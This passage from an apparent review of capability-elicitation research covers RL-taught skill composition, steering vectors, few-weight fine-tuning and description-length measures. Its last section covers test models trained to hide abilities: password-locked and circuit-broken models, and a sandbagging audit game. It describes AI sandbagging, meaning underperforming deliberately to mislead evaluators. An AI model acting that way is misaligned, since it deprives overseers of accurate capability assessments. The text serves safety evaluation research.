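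If a base model already solves 96% of a benchmark in 256 attempts, the benchmark has almost no room to show that training added anything new. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) use the term "reranking illusion" for the mistake that results, since averages over problems of mixed difficulty can hide a real gain on the hard ones. To leave more room for improvement, they wrote 25 small functions that rearrange or edit a string of letters, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model until it could apply each function from its name alone. They then used reinforcement learning on problems that chained two functions together, and tested the model on chains of functions that it had not seen combined.

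Reinforcement learning on chains of at most two functions raised accuracy from 5% to about 30% on three-function chains and from 1% to 15% on four-function chains. Reinforcement learning on single functions left accuracy on these longer chains near zero, and fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions to two-function problems also did little. On the harder chains, the trained model's pass@k was substantially higher than the starting model's, which stayed near zero even with many attempts.

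Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition, since the model already had every component. Yuan and colleagues define a new skill as a way of combining existing abilities that lets a model solve problems it previously could not. That definition suits a danger assessment quite well, since thresholds concern whole tasks.

Other studies also found that training on isolated skills is not enough. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning greatly improved separate mathematical skills, but the improvement did not reliably carry over to problems that combined them, and accuracy on problems that needed a new strategy stayed near zero. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, but training on the skills alone might not produce the combination. *Composition-RL*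 (2026) trained models of 4 to 30 billion parameters on pairs of linked problems and tested them on chains of three. The smallest model reached 69.4% average accuracy, against 40.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Because this is an average over single attempts, it cannot show whether the base model would have matched it with more attempts.

Studies disagree about what a model needs before reinforcement learning can teach it to combine skills. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning extended a model's ability from two-part problems to chains of three to five parts only if the model had first seen worked two-part examples. Without those examples, the model learned nothing about combining skills, even though it had each one separately. The paper notes the tension with Yuan and colleagues, whose model needed no such examples. Like *Select and Improve*, Qu's experiments,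 described in the previous section, needed some supervised training on combined examples first. The most likely explanation for the difference is that Yuan and colleagues began with a large pretrained model, whose training data presumably included many combined procedures in ordinary text and code.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, removed that uncertainty by controlling the pretraining data. They trained a small network from scratch on an invented language in which letters expand into strings and strings contract back into letters. The task was to contract a long string to a single letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, working one contraction at a time would exceed that limit, so the model has to merge steps. For example, if "ae" contracts to "c" and "bc" to "a", the model can go straight from "bae" to "a".

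In 1,024 attempts the pretrained network solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels. After reinforcement learning on only the three easier levels, it solved problems at the hardest two within 16 attempts. The researchers could check every step against the rules of the language, and found that this training had built up a stock of valid merged steps, which the model reused on later problems. The merged steps began to spread after roughly 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered single steps by about 12,500. A network that had seen just as many contractions in pretraining, but seldom several in a row, did not develop merged steps in the same way.

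Abdulsalam and colleagues then repeated the test with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. They used 40 problems at each of four rising levels of difficulty, and the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of them in 16 attempts. The starting model rarely solved any in 1,024 attempts. But it solved 39 of 40 circuits that were small enough to work through one gate at a time, so a higher token limit might have let it solve many of the larger ones too. Training gave the model a shorter way to solve the circuits. An evaluator who sampled the starting model 1,024 times but never raised the token limit would have concluded, perhaps wrongly, that it could not do the task.

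*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case for ordinary reasoning problems. According to Abdulsalam and colleagues' summary of the paper, prolonged reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve some problems that its base model fails even under extensive sampling.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tackled the same problems with help from a teacher model. Since reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce when every attempt fails, they first sampled 256 answers per training problem to find the problems at or just beyond the limit of what the model could solve. The teacher wrote worked solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems in each round. They fine-tuned the model on the solutions, ran reinforcement learning on problems in a suitable range of difficulty, and repeated the cycle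 three times.

Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The starting models had failed 538 problems between them in 256 attempts, and the curriculum brought 226 of these within reach. (It also lost 38 that the starting models had solved.)

The study is weaker evidence about base models than its title suggests. The teacher's solutions brought in outside information, and the paper reports no run with those solutions alone, so its results don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed. At least three of the five "base" models had already gone through post-training. Some starting scores are also suspiciously low. Qwen3-8B solved only 12.2% of the 2025 AIME problems in 256 attempts, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured 68.3% for that model's base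 version on four years of AIME problems. The prompt, a length limit or something else in the set-up probably held the model back, and part of the measured gain may be recovery from that. Ordinary reinforcement learning brought the same model to 36.7%, slightly more than the curriculum did.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Starting model's success on the test problems | Training | Outcome |
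|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | Often 60–96% in 256 attempts | Reinforcement learning; up to 450 steps in the team's own runs, 832 for a programming model trained by others | Starting model level or ahead at large *k* |
| Zhang and colleagues | 62% in 256 attempts (4B model) | Reinforcement learning, 460 steps | Tie at 256 attempts |
| Yuan and colleagues | 5% or less in one attempt | Reinforcement learning on shorter chains, about 600 steps | Trained model well ahead on longer chains |
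| Abdulsalam and colleagues | 0% in 1,024 attempts at the hardest levels | Reinforcement learning on easier levels, more than 12,500 iterations | Trained model solves some within 16 attempts |
| Cai and colleagues | 10–95% in 256 attempts | Teacher's solutions, then reinforcement learning, three rounds | Trained model 9.8 points ahead on average |

The starting model's success rate seems to matter most. If the model already solves most problems given many attempts, training mainly makes those successes more reliable. When it solves almost none, the trained model can pull ahead of it, provided that training has some successes to build on. Yuan and colleagues trained a model on two-function chains, which it sometimes got right, and it improved on chains that it had almost never gotten right. Abdulsalam and colleagues likewise trained on easier levels and tested on harder ones. A score of zero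 on a dangerous task, even at large *k*, therefore doesn't bound the model's capability if someone can train it on easier related tasks.

The length of training explains less. In the invented language, a researcher who stopped after 4,000 iterations would have seen little beyond improvement on single steps, so short runs can miss something. But Yuan and colleagues got their result in about 600 steps, while Yue and colleagues saw coverage fall as training went on. Longer training probably helps when the problems reward new combinations, and reduces coverage when they reward getting familiar answers right more often.

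These results do not transfer easily to the systems that worry regulators. The models tested had at most 32 billion parameters and mostly answered mathematics problems or puzzles in a single response. Frontier developers train far larger models as agents, which act, observe the result and try again. Yue and colleagues suggest that the lack of such interaction may be why they found no new abilities. A stronger base model will also succeed occasionally at many more tasks, which gives reinforcement learning more successes to reinforce. A tie on AIME at 256 attempts is therefore weak evidence that training will add nothing to a frontier model's ability to run a cyberattack.

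### When many attempts help an attacker

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the *k* sampled answers is correct, whether or not anyone could identify the correct one. Yue and colleagues chose the measure to find the limits of a model's reasoning, and say they did not intend it to assess practical usefulness. A high score at large *k* should worry an evaluator more when right answers are easier to tell from wrong ones.

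In software exploitation, successful attempts are often easy to identify. An attacker with a copy of the target program can run every attempt on it and see which ones work. If one attempt in 100 works, 256 attempts give a 92% chance of at least one success, and nobody has to read the failures. A base model with a poor single-attempt score may then be nearly as useful to the attacker as its trained version, so an evaluator should test it with as many attempts as an attacker could make. Repeated sampling helps less if the attacker has no copy and must try each exploit on a live system, where failures may alert the defenders.

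Someone with no way to check answers can still take the most common one, but will miss many problems that the model sometimes solves. Zhang and colleagues' base model solved 30% of the 120 AIME problems at least once in 16 attempts, but its most common answer was right for only 17%. For the trained model, the figures were 40% and 26%.

Wet-lab biology protocols are even harder to check, because the only conclusive test may be to run the experiment. Suppose, with invented figures, that each experiment takes two weeks and that reinforcement learning raises the share of a model's protocols that work from one in 100 to one in five. Both the base model and the trained model would score above 90% at pass@256. But someone trying protocols one at a time would need an average of 100 experiments, or nearly four years, with the base model, and five experiments, or ten weeks, with the trained one.

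## Steering and very small weight changes

Repeated sampling depends on a base model producing a good answer by chance. Researchers can also intervene in the network directly, by adding a vector to its activations or retraining a few of its weights, and measure how much of a trained model's performance the base model then reaches. They reason that such a small intervention cannot teach an ability, so any ability it brings out must already have been in the network.

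This argument is convincing for a broad skill tested on many new problems. Two hundred bytes, about the length of a long sentence, could hardly contain the answers to 500 competition problems or a general method for solving them. The argument is less convincing when the missing piece is small. Someone who knows everything about opening a safe except its six-digit combination lacks only about 20 bits of information, and a tiny intervention could supply them. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how much information the intervention adds compared with how much the model was missing.

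### How a steering vector works

A language model processes text in layers. After each layer, every token has a hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers that the next layer takes as input. Some behaviours correspond roughly to directions in the space of hidden states, so shifting the hidden state in one of these directions makes the corresponding behaviour more likely.

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, describe a common way to find such a direction. The researcher runs the model on *N* texts that show the behaviour and *M* texts that lack it, averages the hidden states at a chosen layer for each group, and subtracts one average from the other:

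`v = (1/N)·Σ h(y⁺) − (1/M)·Σ h(y⁻)`

As the model generates text, the researcher replaces the hidden state *h* with *h* + α*v* at the chosen layer and tokens, where α sets the strength. Later layers then use the altered state. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers. If the average is (3, 1) for texts with emojis and (1, 2) for texts without, *v* is (2, −1), and steering at α = 0.5 turns a state of (4, 4) into (5, 3.5).

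A vector computed as a difference of averages may pick up something that accompanies a behaviour without causing it. Researchers can instead freeze the model's weights and train the vector until the model produces the desired text. *LOFIT*, from 2024, trained vectors for between 3% and 10% of a model's attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. These vectors worked better than those from earlier steering methods on truthfulness and reasoning tasks. Across seven tasks, they performed about as well as LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, although *LOFIT* trained far fewer numbers.

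Training a steering vector makes it harder to claim that the resulting capability was latent in the model, because the vector can absorb information from the training texts. A vector of 5,000 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 10,000 bytes, as much as a few pages of prose. A network probably can't use most of that capacity, but the capacity is not negligible.

### Steering a base model through a chain of reasoning

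In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) used trained vectors to study how a reasoning model differs from its base model. They hypothesized that base models can already carry out the individual steps of reasoning, and that later training teaches them when to use each one.

To find those steps, they collected 430,122 sentences that reasoning models had written while answering exam questions, and averaged the hidden states over each sentence. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds each averaged state from a few entries in a dictionary. Limiting the dictionary to between 5 and 50 entries, with at most three active per sentence, forced the sentences into broad groups. Another AI model read samples from each group and named it. The groups included restating the problem, doing arithmetic and checking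 one's own progress, and 10 to 20 of them described the reasoning fairly well.

For each group, the researchers trained a vector that made the base model more likely to write the reasoning model's next sentence and less likely to write its own. They also trained a general "bias" vector to capture what reasoning texts have in common, such as use of the first person.

The base model then generated answers to new problems while the reasoning model processed the same text. At each token, the autoencoder used the reasoning model's hidden state to identify the kind of step that should come next. The system added the matching vector to the base model's activations at several strengths and kept the resulting token to which the reasoning model assigned the highest probability.

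The table gives some of the results on GSM8K and MATH500. "Gap recovered" is the steered model's improvement over the base model, divided by the reasoning model's improvement over the base model.

| Base model | Reasoning model | Benchmark | Base | Steered | Reasoning | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | GSM8K | 37.8% | 63.4% | 83.4% | 56% |
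| Llama 3.1 8B | Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | MATH500 | 27.8% | 29.6% | 79.8% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | MATH500 | 59.1% | 74.6% | 85.7% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | MATH500 | 59.4% | 74.6% | 86.0% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | QwQ-32B | GSM8K | 92.6% | 94.8% | 96.4% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | QwQ-32B | MATH500 | 63.4% | 84.4% | 86.4% | 91% |

In the 91% case, which the paper emphasises, the system steered 12% of tokens. Recovery was much lower in other cases, and close to zero for Llama on MATH500. The unsteered 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 59.4% in one comparison and 63.4% in another on the same benchmark, so differences of a few points mean little.

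Venhoff and colleagues have since revised the paper and added four models from the Open-Reasoner-Zero series, which they class as trained by reinforcement learning. In the revised experiments, steering recovers about 76% of the gap for models of this kind but only about 11% for models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning that they were fine-tuned on its written reasoning. This fits Yue and colleagues' results for a distilled model: outside demonstrations seem to add something that steering can't find in the base model. (The revised paper also classes QwQ-32B as having had a mixture of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the 91% result does not isolate either.)

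In one of the revised paper's examples, the task is to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c|, given that ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 whenever x is between 0 and 1. The unsteered base model gave a wrong answer. The steered model first got 1, rejected it as too low, tried some specific values and found the correct answer, 17. The base model evidently could do the algebra, but it rechecked its first result only when steered.

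### How much the reasoning model contributed

A hybrid's ability can come from its controller as well as from its base model. Venhoff and colleagues argue that about 15 vectors are too few to encode the answers to hundreds of different problems. That is true, but the reasoning model also reads every problem and influences the answer as the base model writes it.

By a rough calculation, the system could pass on up to about 470 bits in a 1,000-token response. If it steers 12% of the tokens, it makes 120 choices, and each choice among 15 vectors can carry up to 3.9 bits. An answer between 0 and 999 needs only 10 bits. The calculation leaves out the choice among candidate tokens. Nothing suggests that the system was passing on answers in code, but it could have passed on a good deal of problem-specific guidance.

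This is a practical concern because Zhang and colleagues' base model gained most of the benefit of training when the trained model chose only about 4% of its tokens. A controller that influences 12% of tokens could therefore make most of the important decisions, even if the base model carries them out.

To see which parts of the hybrid mattered, Venhoff and colleagues removed or scrambled them in the 32-billion-parameter test with QwQ-32B on MATH500:

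| Set-up | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 63.4% |
| Bias vector only | 76.8% |
| Bias vector, plus random directions in place of the trained vectors | 77.2% |
| Bias vector, plus trained vectors chosen at random | 77.8% |
| Full hybrid | 84.4% |
| Reasoning model | 86.4% |

The bias vector alone produced 13 of the 21 points of improvement. It is the same for every problem, so it carries no information about which step to take next. This result is good evidence for latent ability, and better than the headline result, because it depends much less on the reasoning model's judgement. It fits less well with the claim that reasoning models mainly learn *when* to use their skills, since choosing the right vector at the right time added only about 7 points. The reasoning model may still have contributed to the bias-only result, because the researchers describe changing the vectors and their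 timing but not removing the step in which that model picks the most probable token.

The revised method still runs the reasoning model alongside the base model and steers where their predicted tokens differ. The researchers trained its vectors on 9,794 questions, about half of which came from a mathematics collection that does not overlap with MATH500. A small network sets how strongly to steer each time. Its first layer has 512 units that each take the whole hidden state as input, so for a state of 5,000 numbers this layer alone has more than 2.5 million weights. That is very small compared with a model with billions of weights, but much larger than a single vector.

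The prompts also affect how big the gap looks. In the revised experiments, the reasoning models receive an instruction to reason step by step, while the base and steered models get only the question and a space for the answer. This difference was meant to ensure that any reasoning came from the vectors and not from the prompt. An evaluator would want to know how much of the gap would close if the base models were given the same instruction without steering.

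### Training a few weights

Retraining a few weights removes the controller problem, because no second model is needed once training ends. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, describes experiments that trained only randomly chosen weights and compared the result with the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training 10 to 100 weights could recover up to 50% of the performance gap between those two models, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%.

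A logistic curve fitted the relationship between the number of trained weights and the share of the gap recovered. Such a curve is S-shaped, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off near its maximum. In one illustrative form, with *N* as the number of trained weights, the share recovered is:

`R(N) = 1 / (1 + (N₀/N)^s)`

Here *N*₀ is the number of weights that recovers half the gap, and *s* sets how steeply the curve rises. With invented values that give 50% at 100 weights and 95% at 10,000, the curve gives 19% at 10 weights, 81% at 1,000 and 99% at 100,000. Going from 100 to 1,000 weights adds 31 percentage points, and going from 10,000 to 100,000 adds 4. The same pattern held across different task formats, subjects and model families, and for reasoning models.

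The 50% result is stronger evidence of latent ability than the steering experiments are. It came from changing 100 weights, which occupy 200 bytes at 16 bits each, and the researchers chose those weights at random, so their positions carry no information about the task. The 95% result came from changing 10,000 weights, which occupy 20,000 bytes, so training could have taught the model more in that case.

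The number of trained weights limits what training can store, but a developer may still need many examples and a lot of computation to find the right values for a small change. Once someone has found them, they could easily share a 200-byte change in a short message to anyone who already has the model.

*Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024) had already found that training a random selection of weights could come close to full fine-tuning. The number of trained weights mattered more with larger training sets, as one would expect if more data means more to store.

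For reasoning, Venhoff and colleagues cite work by Ward, Riechers and Shai that used rank-1 LoRA, which restricts the change in a weight matrix to the product of one column and one row. A 5,000 by 5,000 matrix has 25 million weights, but a rank-1 change to it has 10,000 adjustable numbers. According to Venhoff and colleagues, rank-1 LoRA recovered between 73% and 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning. They also cite an experiment in which reinforcement learning on one carefully chosen problem markedly improved a model's reasoning. One problem can't cover the range of mathematics in a benchmark, so most of what the model used must have come from earlier training.

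### Telling elicitation from teaching

The number of trained weights is only a crude measure of how much a model has learned. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring the learned information in bits. They start from the standard link between prediction and compression. If a model assigns the correct answer a probability *p*, compressing that answer with the model takes −log₂ *p* bits. This is 0 bits when the probability is 1 and 2 bits when it is one in four.

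During fine-tuning, the model predicts each answer before training on it. Adding up the costs gives the total needed to send all the answers to someone who has the same starting model and trains it in the same way. Excess description length, or EDL, is this total minus what the same number of new answers would cost under the finished model:

`EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*)`

The first term adds up the loss ℓ on each answer *yᵢ*, measured just before the model trains on that example. In the second term, *n* is the number of training examples and L_test(θ*) is the finished model's average loss on unseen examples. The difference estimates how much generally useful information the model took from the training data.

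Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models start at 2 bits per answer and end at 0.2 after 100 examples. The first drops to 0.2 after one example, so its total is 2 + 99 × 0.2, or 21.8 bits. Subtracting 100 × 0.2 leaves an EDL of 1.8 bits. The second stays at 2 bits for 50 examples before dropping to 0.2, so its total is 110 bits and its EDL is 90. An evaluator who tested the models only before and after training would see no difference, even though the second took 50 times as much information from the data.

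A model that has a skill but does not know what the user wants may need very little information to use it correctly. Donoway and colleagues note that the question "What is 2 + 2?" could be answered with "4", "A simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". One example can show which kind of answer is wanted without teaching the model any arithmetic. But if a task has many separate components, the model may need to see an example of each before it can generalise. If there are *n* equally common components, covering them all takes about *n* log *n* randomly drawn examples.

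As the training set grows, EDL per example should therefore fall from the start in elicitation, because later examples add little, but it may rise first in teaching. The second model in the invented example would have an EDL of zero after 20 examples, because it had not yet improved, and 0.9 bits per example after 100.

An experiment by Donoway and colleagues supports this reading. Teaching a model a relevant skill beforehand, such as multiplication in a particular notation, reduced the information it needed for a later task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and changed the teaching curve into an elicitation curve. When they shuffled the answers, EDL fell almost to zero, as it should when there is nothing general to learn. *Bits That Count*, presented at ICML in 2026, found that a few bits from a single example could often unlock a large share of a model's maximum performance, and that teaching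 needed orders of magnitude more information to reach a comparable level.

Donoway and colleagues also found a limit on how much information each trained weight could hold before small-scale fine-tuning fell behind full fine-tuning. The limit was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained weight for elicitation and more than 1 bit for teaching. They regard the theoretical basis for these limits as an open question, so the limits are not yet a general test for latent ability.

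Some of the rapid recovery in few-weight experiments could come from the model learning the answer format. A base model that knows the answer but writes it in the wrong form may score zero, then improve sharply once a few examples show it what to write. This would still be elicitation, but it would not show that harder parts of the task were equally easy to elicit. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the tokens that contain the answer itself. Their analysis covers only supervised fine-tuning and needs extending before anyone applies it to reinforcement learning.

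### Steering methods that are no longer small

Researchers now use "steering" for interventions of very different sizes. In *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) froze the models and trained an added network, called a gate, that sets how much to amplify individual neurons for each question. They trained the gate by reinforcement learning on 70% of a benchmark and tested it on another 20%. Across seven models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions in 14 subjects, rose by 1.1 to 6.9 percentage points.

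The gate has a hidden layer of 2,048 units. For a model with 10,000 neurons in each layer, its two main weight matrices would contain about 41 million numbers, far more than were trained in the few-weight experiments. An intervention can therefore be large even when the model is frozen. The gate could have learned some of what it needed from the training questions. The improvement also transferred unevenly. With a gate trained only on MMLU-Pro, scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose by up to 5 points and never fell, while changes on GSM8K ranged from a gain of 0.6 points to a loss of 2.3.

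In *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) optimise a separate vector for every token position in the response to a single prompt. They add these vectors just before the model's output layer and adjust them to raise a reward, such as one based on testing the program the model writes. A 500-token response with 4,000 numbers per hidden state would involve 2 million adjustable numbers. Strong enough vectors at that point could in principle force the model to write almost any text, including text it would never have produced by itself.

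Their method limits this by penalising changes to the model's token probabilities, and it achieved the highest average reward in six of seven combinations of model and task. It may be an effective way to search for a good answer, but the search uses repeated feedback from the evaluator, so we can't tell from a success how much the model already knew and how much the feedback supplied.

### When steering fails

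Even a simple behaviour can be hard to steer reliably. Fan and colleagues generated 1.4 million steered responses from three small instruction-tuned models, covering 150 targets such as using emojis, asking a clarifying question or mentioning machine learning. They counted an attempt as successful if the response showed the target and answered the prompt coherently. The success rate ranged from 11% to 23%, depending on the model and method.

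Steering failed when it was too weak to produce the behaviour or so strong that it ruined the answer, for instance by producing a string of emojis. The best strength varied widely between targets. It also varied between methods and models, in some cases by a factor of 20. The overall success rate includes many attempts at unsuitable strengths, so an evaluator who tuned the strength for each target would succeed more often. Fan and colleagues could also predict the outcome moderately well from the first few tokens, which reduces the computation needed for tuning. But their targets were styles and topics, and the success rate for steering an ability could be quite different.

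A vector that raises accuracy on one subject can lower it on another. Before building their gate, Pan and colleagues amplified a fixed set of neurons by fixed amounts in a 3-billion-parameter model. Average accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose by only 1.4 points, but chemistry rose by 5.3 and philosophy fell by 5.0, so an evaluator who looked only at the average would miss most of the effect.

A more basic difficulty is that the evaluator has to know what to steer towards. Fan and colleagues needed examples with and without each target behaviour, and Venhoff and colleagues needed text from a finished reasoning model to train the vectors. An evaluator testing a new base model for a dangerous ability may have neither. Most of this method's successes therefore reproduce an ability that another version of the model has already shown, which makes the method a poor way to predict what the next round of post-training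 will bring out.

The evidence also comes mostly from mathematics, exam questions, short programs and writing style. Few studies have tested steering on dangerous tasks or on agents that work for hours. We can't tell from results on MATH500 whether an intervention that helps with one paragraph of reasoning would degrade an agent's output over thousands of actions or help the agent notice and fix its mistakes.

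### What an evaluator can conclude

If a steered model completes a dangerous task, that result is a lower bound on what someone with the weights and a similar intervention could do, even if the intervention taught the model something. A thief with a copy of the weights, or anyone using an open model, can apply the same steering vector. Customers of a closed product usually can't access its activations, so the result is weaker evidence of what they could do, although a fine-tuning service might let them produce a similar effect.

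Before attributing the success to the base model, the evaluator should remove any stronger model from the process and report how many parameters the intervention trained, how many examples it used and what feedback it received. As a control, the evaluator can fit the same kind of intervention to a much weaker model using the same data. If the weaker model also succeeds, the intervention or its training data may have supplied the ability. If only the original model succeeds, and does so on varied problems after very little training, there is good evidence that the ability was latent in it. The developer should then assume that others could also bring it out with little training.

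A steering failure supports a much weaker conclusion than a success does, because the vector may have pointed in the wrong direction, the evaluator may have chosen the wrong layer or strength, or the ability may not correspond to a single direction. In *The Elicitation Game*, steering missed hidden abilities that other methods recovered. A developer should therefore never place a model below a capability threshold based on a steering failure alone, and should try fine-tuning next.

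Fine-tuning can also make a model's failure more informative. If the model improves only after extensive training on good examples, and the information it absorbs follows the pattern for teaching, it probably lacked the ability at the start. The amount of data it needed then gives the developer a rough estimate of how much an attacker would have to collect, though a better training method could need less.

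## Tests on models with deliberately hidden abilities

If fine-tuning raises a model's score from 30% to 60%, the evaluator does not know whether the model could have reached 90%. Researchers can avoid this problem by hiding an ability themselves. They train a model to answer well when the prompt contains a password and badly otherwise, then try to recover the ability without the password. They call these models "model organisms", after the mice and flies that biologists study to learn about other species.

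The researchers can also measure the score with the password, so they can calculate the share of the gap that each method recovers. This is the same calculation as in the steering experiments, except that the target here is a known ability.

Suppose a model scores 30% without the password and 70% with it. If prompting brings the score to 40% and fine-tuning brings it to 66%, prompting has recovered 25% of the hidden performance and fine-tuning 90%.

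### Password-locked models

The design comes from *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024). The researchers took pretrained models with about 7 billion parameters and trained them to imitate a much weaker model whenever the password was absent. They locked four abilities this way: writing programs, solving math problems, explaining what is wrong with code, and answering multiple-choice exam questions.

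The locks were easy to undo. On the three tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 worked hardly better than four. The demonstration presumably just showed the model which of its two ways of answering to use. The exam questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single correct letter carries much less information than a worked answer.

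Poor demonstrations limited recovery, no matter how many were used. Locked models trained on demonstrations from Llama 7B became better than Llama 7B but often scored far below their own results with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities after fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and that this finding about poor demonstrations weakens the conclusions one can draw from such a test. The same difficulty arises whenever a model is better at a task than the people who write its demonstrations.

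Recovery also spread between subjects. Demonstrations from one category of mathematics problem unlocked the others, and in a model locked on both programming and mathematics, demonstrations of one generally helped with the other. This mostly held even when each subject had its own password, though the results for exam subjects were uneven. But demonstrations from a subject the researchers had never locked did not work very well. Training a model on harmless tasks to bring out a dangerous ability may work poorly for the same reason.

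The researchers then tried reinforcement learning, for cases where nobody can write good demonstrations but someone can recognise a correct answer. In one method, the model attempted 640 problems, trained on 64 of its best answers, and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and code criticism. It did much worse in mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a weak model that solved very few problems, which left training little to reinforce. A model locked into producing random tokens did not improve. Training also depended on early successes in Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' puzzle experiments, but here the researchers knew the ability was present.

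### The Elicitation Game

*The Elicitation Game*, which Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues presented at ICML in 2025, compared a wider range of methods on two kinds of test model. Some were ordinary password-locked models. The others were "circuit-broken", meaning further training disrupted their internal activations when the password was absent, which made the ability harder to recover. The tasks were programming problems and multiple-choice questions related to weapons of mass destruction.

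On the multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability in both kinds of model, although the circuit-broken ones took more effort and responded best to combined techniques. Steering failed. On the programming problems, only fine-tuning recovered the circuit-broken models' ability. One version that worked was anti-refusal training, which trains a model to comply with harmful requests. The difference between tasks is plausible because a multiple-choice answer needs one correct letter, while a program needs hundreds of correct tokens in a row, and most dangerous tasks are more like writing a program.

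*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) later tested several methods on the same two kinds of model, built from the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Password-locked, from base | Password-locked, from instruct | Circuit-broken, from base | Circuit-broken, from instruct |
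|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Random noise added to the weights | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Training a few parameters in selected attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

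Prompting beat ordinary fine-tuning on the password-locked models, which seems to contradict the ranking in *The Elicitation Game*. Fine-tuning probably did worse because it used only a few demonstrations, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues had needed hundreds for multiple-choice questions. Each of three methods comes first in at least one of the four columns, so an evaluator who relied on any one of them would sometimes miss a large part of the ability.

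Niyigaba and colleagues also tested four models with 20 to 70 billion parameters that had only been instructed to underperform. Fine-tuning on a few demonstrations worked better than putting five examples in the prompt for three of the models, while the examples worked better for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The difference was largest for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which scored 74% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, after LoRA fine-tuning and 20% with the examples.

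Steering has done better since 2025, but only under favourable conditions. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) overwrote one coordinate of the hidden state at a single layer in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On models without circuit breaking, this recovered at least 70% of the gap in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%. On circuit-broken models, the median was 2%. They used runs in which the model answered honestly to find the right value for the coordinate. An evaluator who suspects a model of hiding abilities usually has no such runs or cannot identify them.

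### Larger models and stronger concealment

The UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic ran a more realistic test, in which the evaluators did not know which models had hidden abilities. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models, two with hidden abilities, and a blue team tried to identify those two. The two models, Cedar and Oak, each had 70 billion parameters. Cedar imitated an 8-billion-parameter model on a wide range of tasks, while Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises.

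In the first phase, the blue team could read transcripts, try prompts and examine activations, but could not train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly and concluded that Cedar was the only one fit to deploy. Prompting misled the team because some prompts raised honest models' scores more than Cedar's.

Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of the task restored full performance in both Cedar and Oak, though the blue team ran out of time to try it on Oak during the game. It also raised some honest models' scores, so it was better at removing concealment than at detecting it. On the hacking exercises, it raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points, compared with only 13 for the password. The score with the password is therefore another lower bound on ability, though a much better one than evaluators usually have.

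Other kinds of training were less reliable. Anti-refusal training, which had worked in *The Elicitation Game*, improved neither model. According to Taylor and colleagues, earlier studies had often used training data much closer to the test tasks. Demonstrations from one task generally unlocked Cedar's abilities on others, but demonstrations from other tasks did not raise Oak's hacking score. To rule out selective concealment, an evaluator may need good demonstrations of the dangerous task itself, which are hard to produce for something as open-ended as a research project.

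Researchers have since built test models that resist fine-tuning for longer. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to look for security flaws in code, report the types that a weaker model usually finds, and withhold the hard types that the weaker model usually misses. They compared this model with a password-locked one and with the original. The table shows the percentage of hard flaws that each model reported.

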